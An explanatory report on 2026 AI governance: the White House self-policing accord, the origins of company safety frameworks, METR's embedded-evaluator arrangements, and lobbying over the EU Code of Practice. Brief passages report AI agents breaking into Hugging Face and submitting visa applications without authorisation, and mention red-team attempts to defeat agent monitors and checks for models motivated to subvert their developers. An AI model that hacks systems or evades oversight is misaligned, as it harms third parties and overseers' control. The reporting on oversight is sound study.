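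According to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic summary of a Politico story, Zuckerberg told Trump by phone that he opposed such a body and that anyone appointed to regulate AI should share Trump's flexible approach. Politico's sources included a senior White House official, while Meta and Google declined to comment. It isn't clear who initiated the call. Al Bayan says Trump suggested it, but according to the headline of Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, Zuckerberg called Trump.

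The other option was a looser, voluntary scheme like the Motion Picture Association's film ratings. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, had proposed it, and Musk was among its supporters.

The public argument in September was about how fast AI should be developed. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators regardless of what other companies did. The table compares these positions with the accord.

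| Subject | Positions before 29 September | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | Amodei wanted coordination, and Altman and Musk said they agreed with him. Zuckerberg wanted each company to set its own pace, and Huang rejected a pause. | No term |
| Outside checks | Amodei wanted embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic. | An external auditor or evaluator, with no terms on access |
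| New regulator | Hassabis wanted a body like FINRA. Zuckerberg opposed it, and Musk preferred a voluntary scheme. | None, but companies meet to update standards |
| Legislation | OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules. | Laws "may make sense" over time |

The accord is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's on pace and regulation. Its statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" also fits Zuckerberg's view that each laboratory should decide for itself, though the phrase is too common to show who wrote it. Amodei got part of what he wanted on outside checks, since either an embedded evaluator or an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the accord.

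A preference-attainment score would therefore make Zuckerberg look very influential, but there are good reasons to think that the six companies would not have signed anything much stricter without him. On 14 September Trump had dismissed worries about AI as the latest hoax, and Vice President JD Vance had warned that calls for regulation might be a "Trojan horse" for companies that stood to gain from it. The White House also already preferred voluntary schemes. In June Trump had ordered one for government scrutiny of models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials later invited staff from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to look over the finished version, Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*.

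Constantin describes a pattern in which proposed binding reviews become voluntary after the industry contacts the administration. Lobbying would produce that pattern, but it would also occur if the administration had suggested tougher ideas without much intention of adopting them.

Because all six companies had to sign, the text could not be stricter than the least willing of them would accept, so an accord based on Amodei's draft might have ended up much the same. It is easier to believe that Zuckerberg affected whether and when the companies reached an accord. The chief executives had been disagreeing in public for two weeks, and within five days of the dinner six companies had signed a single page.

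He may also have achieved what he wanted in August, if a voluntary accord made a regulator seem unnecessary. Showing that would require evidence that officials dropped the plan for a body like FINRA because of the accord. Officials still saw financial regulation as a model. Jay Clayton, who took charge of the administration's AI policy in October, has pointed to the risk-management methods of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve.

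### Which layers already existed

AI Central, a newsletter that opposes the accord, argues that every signatory already operated all four layers. The Associated Press report, published by WSVN as *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, describes only "some" of the steps as things the companies already did in some form or had previously promised. Neither source examines each company, and how much is known varies considerably by layer.

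Internal controls were the most common. All six companies had published a safety framework of some kind by the end of 2025, so each had at least described how it would watch for dangerous capabilities. The frameworks don't prove that the controls worked. OpenAI had one of the oldest, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The leading laboratories were also familiar with external testing of models, but an audit of controls is a different job, closer to what METR has done from inside Anthropic. An evaluator testing a model for dangerous skills may never see whether an alarm went off when an agent misbehaved, or whether anyone responded.

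Before the accord, OpenAI had an oversight committee, its nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. That committee can halt a release, and two states can enforce the agreements that protect this power. The committee in the accord receives reports and sees that problems are fixed, but has no stated power over releases. The accord therefore gave OpenAI a weaker version of a duty it already had. For xAI, it is unclear which board the accord means, since the company is now part of SpaceX.

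AI Central's claim is hardest to accept for Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips on which the others train their models. The newsletter offers no evidence that Nvidia had a board committee or an external auditor for AI safety. In December the six companies set dates for forming internal teams and hiring auditors. They would hardly have needed to set these dates if all of them already had both, although a company that was ahead might have agreed to a common timetable for the sake of the others.

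### Would the accord let its signatories write the law?

AI Central's main objection is about competition. The six companies chose layers that matched how they were already organised, then wrote that the layers might one day become law. If Congress copied them, the signatories would already comply, while smaller developers, open-weight developers (who publish their models for anyone to run) and independent researchers would have to pay to set up the same layers. The newsletter says that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who was at the lunch, has similarly described the laboratories' safety campaign as a moat against competitors.

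This is partly plausible, because a board committee and an annual audit cost roughly the same whether a company has 200 employees or 20,000, so a uniform rule would burden small firms more. But the accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, and a law with the same scope would not apply to most small developers and researchers. Microsoft and Amazon are also large, established companies and would have had the same reason to want protection from competitors. Their decision not to sign fits the theory poorly, unless they expected to benefit from the rules anyway.

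The newsletter also overstates its case by claiming that the accord asks for less than any signatory had publicly demanded. That is fair to say of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Zuckerberg had been arguing against a regulator and Huang against a pause, so the accord if anything asks for slightly more than they had.

The four layers are also too vague to burden anyone much, whether inside or outside the group. Most of the cost of a future law would depend on what counts as an adequate control or a proper audit. The companies have agreed to work on those standards together at regular meetings, and that is where they could pre-write the law, if they do. Later on, an investigator could compare the industry's standards with the text of a bill, which would be much better evidence than the accord's single sentence about codification. (The tests for regulatory capture come in a later section.)

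Other critics object that the accord does too little. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race between developers would reduce the harm. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to rely so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan, by contrast, thought that the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including on safety. The critics' objections are compatible with AI Central's, because an accord that requires little of its signatories today can still become the template for a law that costs their competitors a lot.

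The signatories have mostly replied that the accord is only a beginning. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei stressed that it was just "a start" and told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. Zuckerberg also called the accord a start, but he and Amodei had wanted quite different next steps. Sacks, by contrast, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, thanks to Trump's leadership. Under the accord, the companies will carry out the controls whether or not a law requires them. The signatories don't seem to have directly addressed the charge about competitors.

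### From October to December 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which has 120 days to report. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Campaigners who had no part in the accord are therefore officially invited to comment on what follows it.

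Some people have better access than that. The force's charter makes Ferguson a vice chair and lists Sacks as an external participant, according to media reports relayed in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At its first meeting, the force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Zuckerberg and Huang have been on that council since March, while Musk and Altman were left off it, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*. Zuckerberg and Huang, who reportedly did most to produce the accord, are therefore among the advisers on the risks it is meant to control. So far this shows only that they have access, since the council could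 still recommend rules that neither of them wants.

Clayton went beyond the accord on 17 October when he said that the force was considering whether developers should have to report incidents, after Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The four layers do not require companies to tell the government anything. Clayton also said that developers are responsible if their products hack websites. Democrats were unimpressed, and Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the force had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

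On 3 December the force met the signatories, and the White House published a timetable, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes:

- By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls. Each also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

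Semafor judged that the meeting added heft to the agreement, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines fill one of the gaps that critics pointed out in October, although an administration that wanted to show progress had reason to set them anyway. The accord still has no penalty for missing them. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards that they would presumably check. If the 120 days run from Trump's announcement, the task force's own report is due on 1 February, the day after the companies' last deadline, which leaves it almost no time to check whether they complied.

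## Where did the companies' own safety frameworks come from?

Most signatories of the White House accord had already written rules similar to its four layers into their own safety frameworks. These frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each threshold triggers. No law required the frameworks when the first ones appeared in 2023. Much of the idea came from ARC Evals, a small nonprofit team in Berkeley, California, later renamed METR.

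### The first frameworks

ARC Evals started inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In March 2023, ARC Evals reported on tests of GPT-4 and Claude, run in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 26 September it published a proposal for **responsible scaling policies**. A developer that adopted one would state which capabilities its current protections could handle, and under what conditions it would stop deploying models or training stronger ones until the protections improved.

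Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy a week earlier, on 19 September. On the same day, according to METR, ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC and become independent. Although Anthropic published first, it thanked ARC Evals when it released the policy, recognised it as the originator of the responsible scaling approach, and wrote that this approach had inspired its own. This is strong evidence of influence because it comes from the party that received the idea, but it doesn't show that ARC Evals wrote any of the policy's text. Anthropic also drew on another source for the structure, modelling its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use when they handle dangerous germs.

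The evidence is thinner for the frameworks that followed:

| Framework | First published | Evidence of a link to ARC Evals | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Anthropic credited ARC Evals | Documented for the idea, not for the wording |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Similar structure and a later date | Similar only |
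| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | DeepMind credited a wider discussion of "responsible capability scaling" | Documented for the discussion, not for ARC Evals in particular |
| Meta's, Microsoft's, Amazon's and xAI's frameworks | 2025 | The companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one | Documented for Seoul |

OpenAI knew ARC Evals well from the GPT-4 tests, but that shows only that ARC Evals had access, not that it influenced OpenAI's framework. The British government is a plausible common source for OpenAI's and DeepMind's frameworks. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies on a list of subjects that included "responsible capability scaling". British officials may have taken the idea from ARC Evals, in which case ARC Evals influenced DeepMind indirectly.

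METR has since compared the companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve companies had published a framework by the time METR updated the comparison in December 2025. The common elements include capability thresholds, security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model), and conditions for halting deployment or development. But METR chose which elements to compare, and it had proposed several of them in 2023. A company that worked only from the Seoul commitments would match many of the elements without having read METR's proposal.

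### The pause commitment

ARC Evals had put the conditions for stopping at the centre of its proposal, so the pause clause is a good test of how much of the idea survived. Anthropic changed it in stages:

- In September 2023 it committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models outran its ability to provide the matching safeguards. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.
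- In October 2024 it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case to the US government for regulation.
- In February 2026 it dropped the commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

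The exception had therefore widened from rogue states to ordinary rivals more than a year before the promise was dropped. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025. This match is at step 3 on the evidence scale (matching text without a record) because both companies faced the same competitors and could have written similar clauses independently.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish roadmaps for improving its safeguards and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. It said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not followed with rules of their own, and that no company could put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

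Kaplan's reason is close to the commentators' main explanation, which is competition. Anthropic argued on safety grounds that a pause by one company would leave the field to less careful ones, while critics thought the company was protecting its business. Readers can't tell from the text which motive was behind the change, because either would have led to it.

Some commentators also pointed to the US Defense Department, which was threatening Anthropic that same week over the company's limits on military uses of Claude. Little besides the timing supports that explanation. The dispute was about how the military could use the model, not when Anthropic would stop training, and a complete rewrite of the policy must have taken much longer than a week.

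According to TIME, Chris Painter, then METR's policy director, read an early draft of the new policy, so METR had access before the clause was removed. Whatever he advised, the clause was still removed. Painter took the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models.

Anthropic has slowed some training even without the pledge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noted in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety after agents misbehaved. A written commitment is meant to bind a company even when it doesn't want to slow down, but a company that can rewrite the commitment can escape it then.

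### METR's double position

METR proposes standards, tests the companies that adopt them, and needs those companies' permission for much of its testing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its reports on models since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer, and the other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

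This dependence affects what readers learn. Any company participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Participants could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its process and its position on redactions.

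Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with a flat no. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds several links through money and careers:

- Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, gave money to ARC, where METR began. Its main donors are investors in Anthropic.
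- Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work.
- METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

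These ties make the frameworks' origins harder to trace, because people who move between a funder, an evaluator and a company can bring ideas with them, and dated documents may record only the last step. It is still fair to credit ARC Evals with the responsible scaling idea, since Anthropic did so itself, but ARC Evals was closer to Anthropic than a campaign group writing to an attorney general would be.

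In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, and wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. This is evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that METR only wants to please developers. It is harder to judge what METR doesn't ask for, or agrees to leave out, to keep its access. Money is probably less of a constraint, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

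Outsiders can rarely trace METR's private advice. Its confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, and covers its relationships with laboratories, its policy work and its funding (METR, 2026). One exception is the set of recommendations that METR published in October 2025 on OpenAI's safety experiments with gpt-oss, an open-weight model, together with OpenAI's follow-up. Readers can compare the requests with the company's response, as they can in the documents on public rulemaking. The FTC's inquiry, which includes METR, may turn up more such records.

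### METR staff inside Anthropic

When Amodei called for embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, he named METR as an example and compared the role to that of the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Earlier that year, a METR employee had already spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. The new commitment was to give evaluators continuing access like an employee's, though Amodei did not set out the terms in detail.

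Evaluators began to press for terms within a week. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), dated 18 September, more than 100 signatories asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and take no payment that depends on their findings. They also asked each company to embed several organisations with different expertise. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and any limits on evaluators' access.

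Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

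METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, adds that the arrangement separates the six evaluators from the rest of METR's staff. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to use what the team learns when it proposes industry-wide standards.

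The publication terms are the clearest sign of the evaluators' influence. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The record therefore includes an earlier position, a dated request for editorial control, and a later text without a veto, which places it at step 2 on the scale. The evidence for the earlier position is the weakest because it rests on unnamed sources. METR's proposal of 14 October came too late to have changed an agreement that Anthropic announced the next day, though it may have repeated what METR had been requesting in the negotiations.

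Other factors may also have influenced Anthropic. Its chief executive had made a public promise, and refusing to let evaluators publish freely would have embarrassed him. Reuters had reported on the dispute earlier that week.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators examine narrow questions and need approval to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier would receive more information and could publish without approval. Anthropic still decides which tier each evaluator is on. Gyges objects that bank examiners work for a government and a bank can't opt out of them, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic could send them away. Gyges raised this objection before the terms were published, but the terms don't fully answer it. METR's right to publish without a veto is very valuable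 while it has access, but it doesn't prevent Anthropic from ending that access.

### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman had promised to match Amodei's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms below come from OpenAI's and Apollo's statements as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article critical of the result.

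| Subject | METR at Anthropic | The evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | A set topic for each, which for METR is misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable (Apollo's terms) |
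| What staff tell evaluators | Employees may speak as to a colleague, with three exceptions | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. METR's influence is unusually easy to measure here because its request and the result are both published, and OpenAI itself acknowledged that they differ. METR got the subject it wanted, but with a narrower scope. The newsletter reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, so they knew what such access involves, but they also had a grievance against the company.

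Apollo got closer to what it had asked for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, proposed that evaluators should try to verify or falsify a developer's specific claims about safety. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is built around four such claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. This reaches step 2 for the design of the assessment. However, Apollo negotiated the agreement itself, so the design was always likely to match its method, and OpenAI had published principles for outside assessments before Apollo did.

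Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone is ready for this kind of verification. She writes that companies don't usually make structured claims that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, evaluators will have to develop the standard while applying it, which gives them considerable influence over what a framework comes to mean.

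### The November assessment

METR published its most detailed study of Anthropic on 5 November, but under different terms from the embedded team's. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as before.

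For this study Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened, and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers could therefore learn how much was missing but couldn't check the conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drove the speedup would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worried about. He also wrote that the study began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The study therefore can't show how the narrower redaction rules will work.

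The study matters for the framework because one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how much AI speeds up its research. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had accelerated the work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

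In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra went further in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

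Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own thresholds, and McCandlish promised a separate analysis of where the company stood. METR's study can't override that analysis, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to deny crossing a threshold without giving reasons. In 2023, ARC Evals' influence came from supplying the idea of a threshold, whereas the evaluator is now arguing publicly about whether Anthropic has crossed one.

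### Watchdogs and their grades

Other outsiders judge the frameworks without any access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D on planning for existential risk. Low grades are unsurprising because the institute wants more than any framework promises, but a company can still compare its grades with its rivals' and see which documents the panel found lacking.

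The Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors changes to companies' published policies, has produced the clearer cases of a company responding. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed a page about the 2023 White House commitments from its website. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it remained committed to the commitments and would add a section showing how its work matched them, to prevent confusion. This case is at step 2 because the complaint had a date and the company promised a correction in reply. The correction restored a description but added no new duty.

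xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI published the new version in August. The watchdog can't claim the promise, which was xAI's own, and it has only a weak claim to the timing. In July xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which also calls for a framework, so it had another reason to finish the document that summer.

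Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so watchdogs can make a legal argument as well as a moral one when a developer departs from its framework. In February the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI disputed this, calling the framework's wording ambiguous and arguing that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. If a court or the attorney general ever has to decide which reading is correct, they will be interpreting rules that OpenAI wrote for itself.

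## Who shaped the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI?

The European Union also wants safety frameworks from the developers of the most advanced models, and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out what those frameworks should contain. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many different tasks. The code is the best case for comparing what people asked for with what they got, because its drafters published three versions before the final one and several parties made their requests in writing.

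### What the code is for

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. It tells the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice that cover the details (Lacourt, 2024, *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

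There are two accounts of why lawmakers left so much open. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), they added general-purpose AI to the bill late and had no time for the usual process of writing technical standards. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, blames lobbying. It says that tech companies got most of the binding duties weakened during a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023, and that lawmakers moved safeguards on copyright and fundamental rights into a voluntary code. Both accounts could be true, and either way, the code's drafters had to make many decisions that lawmakers had left open.

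Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's guide, says companies that sign the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty, but are not presumed to have complied with the AI Act.

### Thirteen authors and a thousand commenters

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. These chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, and everyone else could only comment. The process ran as follows:

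| Date | Text | Comments due |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 28 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 15 January 2025 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | None |

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports input from over 1,000 stakeholders, but Corporate Europe Observatory says that over 1,000 expressed an interest and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports nearly 430 submissions to the opening consultation.

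Nobody disputes that these comments changed the text. According to the form for commenting on the first draft, which the trade group ACT (2024) published with its response, the final code should reflect the submissions "as far as possible". In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that feedback on the previous version had led to "substantial changes", but they didn't say whose feedback had led to which change.

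Companies also lobbied national governments, whose representatives sit on the AI Board, which had to approve the code along with the Commission. This lobbying is easier to trace in Germany because its lobbying register publishes the papers themselves, which the EU and US registers don't. Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), an entry in that register, lists six papers on the code with their dates and recipients. Google sent five to federal ministries and one to members of the Bundestag, the German parliament.

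The table shows how three contested terms changed from draft to draft.

| Term | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Six listed risks | Mandatory and optional risks | Large-scale illegal discrimination becomes optional | Four named risks, plus others the provider identifies |
| Outside assessment | By independent experts | Kept | Kept | Kept, with exceptions |
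| Copyright in data from third parties | Rules for data from suppliers | "Due diligence" on datasets | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information | No separate measure |

### Which risks count as systemic

Many commenters thought the first draft's list of risks was too speculative. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, complained that it neglected evidence of current risks to fundamental rights "in favor of theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024). The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted "fundamental rights violations at scale" on the list, and the Dutch group ALLAI called the list insufficient in its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024). At least one company agreed. Hugging Face asked for more attention to immediate large-scale risks, according to *Policy Thoughts in the EU AI Act Implementation*, a post by yjernite, who helped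 write the company's response.

The second draft separated "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, from "additional risks for consideration", which providers could choose to ignore. The optional group included risks to fundamental rights, though large-scale illegal discrimination was still in the mandatory group. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, an op-ed carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, traces the two tiers to the first draft.

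Google and Microsoft then argued, in confidential papers to EU governments, that assessing discrimination risk should be optional. Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw both papers, reports that the companies used identical wording. The third draft moved discrimination to a group called "other types of risk for potential consideration". Providers would have to assess that risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most powerful capabilities.

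This is step 2 on the evidence scale, a documented request followed by a matching change. The report doesn't date the papers, but a request to move a risk down to the optional group was probably a reaction to the second draft. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded from the identical wording that the two companies had coordinated, but they may instead have copied from a third text, such as a trade association's. Either way, the chairs had less reason to treat the two requests as independent opinions.

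The papers don't show why the chairs agreed. One possible reason is the argument in Google's two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which it sent to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025, that the list should cover risks providers can effectively reduce "at the model level". Discrimination often depends on how an employer or a bank uses a model, so a drafter could find that argument persuasive without feeling pressure from Google.

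Opponents replied that the Act had already settled the question. On 18 March, CDT pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and that its preamble names bias and discrimination. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, that assessing risks to rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", which they had never intended (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* counted seven signatories, while Corporate Europe Observatory counted eight, including former members.

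In April, civil society participants also countered Google's model-level argument in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025). They argued that the Act requires model providers to assess every systemic risk, even if a company further down the chain has a duty to assess the same one.

The protests seem to have had a limited effect. The final safety chapter names four risks that every signatory has to assess:

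- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control over the model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Providers must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, a somewhat firmer requirement than "potential consideration". *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission's list of what providers must address included threats to fundamental rights. But discrimination never returned to the mandatory list, so Google and Microsoft kept most of what they had asked for.

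### Who checks the models

Companies had less success shaping the Code's provisions on outside assessment. The first draft included a measure titled "Independent expert systemic risk and mitigation assessments". CAIDP supported independent oversight, and after the second draft it asked for independent evaluation protocols.

Google objected to compulsory outside assessments. In its February summary, it argued that they could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks, and that they contradicted the Act's risk-based approach. The same day, it sent members of the Bundestag a one-page German paper, *AI Act Code of Practice*, which called the plan bureaucratic and said it would require outside assessments at every step of development.

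The third draft kept the requirement for external risk assessments. Industry bodies complained that "serious issues remain" and called the assessments burdensome, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The final code still requires independent external evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a provider has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception addresses Google's concern about bottlenecks, but this is only weak evidence of Google's influence, because anyone who knew how few qualified evaluators exist might have thought of it.

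The evaluators had an interest in the clause as well, because it creates demand for their work.

### Copyright

BusinessEurope, a federation of employers, called copyright the "make or break" chapter in a paper to a Swedish ministry. A person at an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also resisted external evaluation, but said this was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright.

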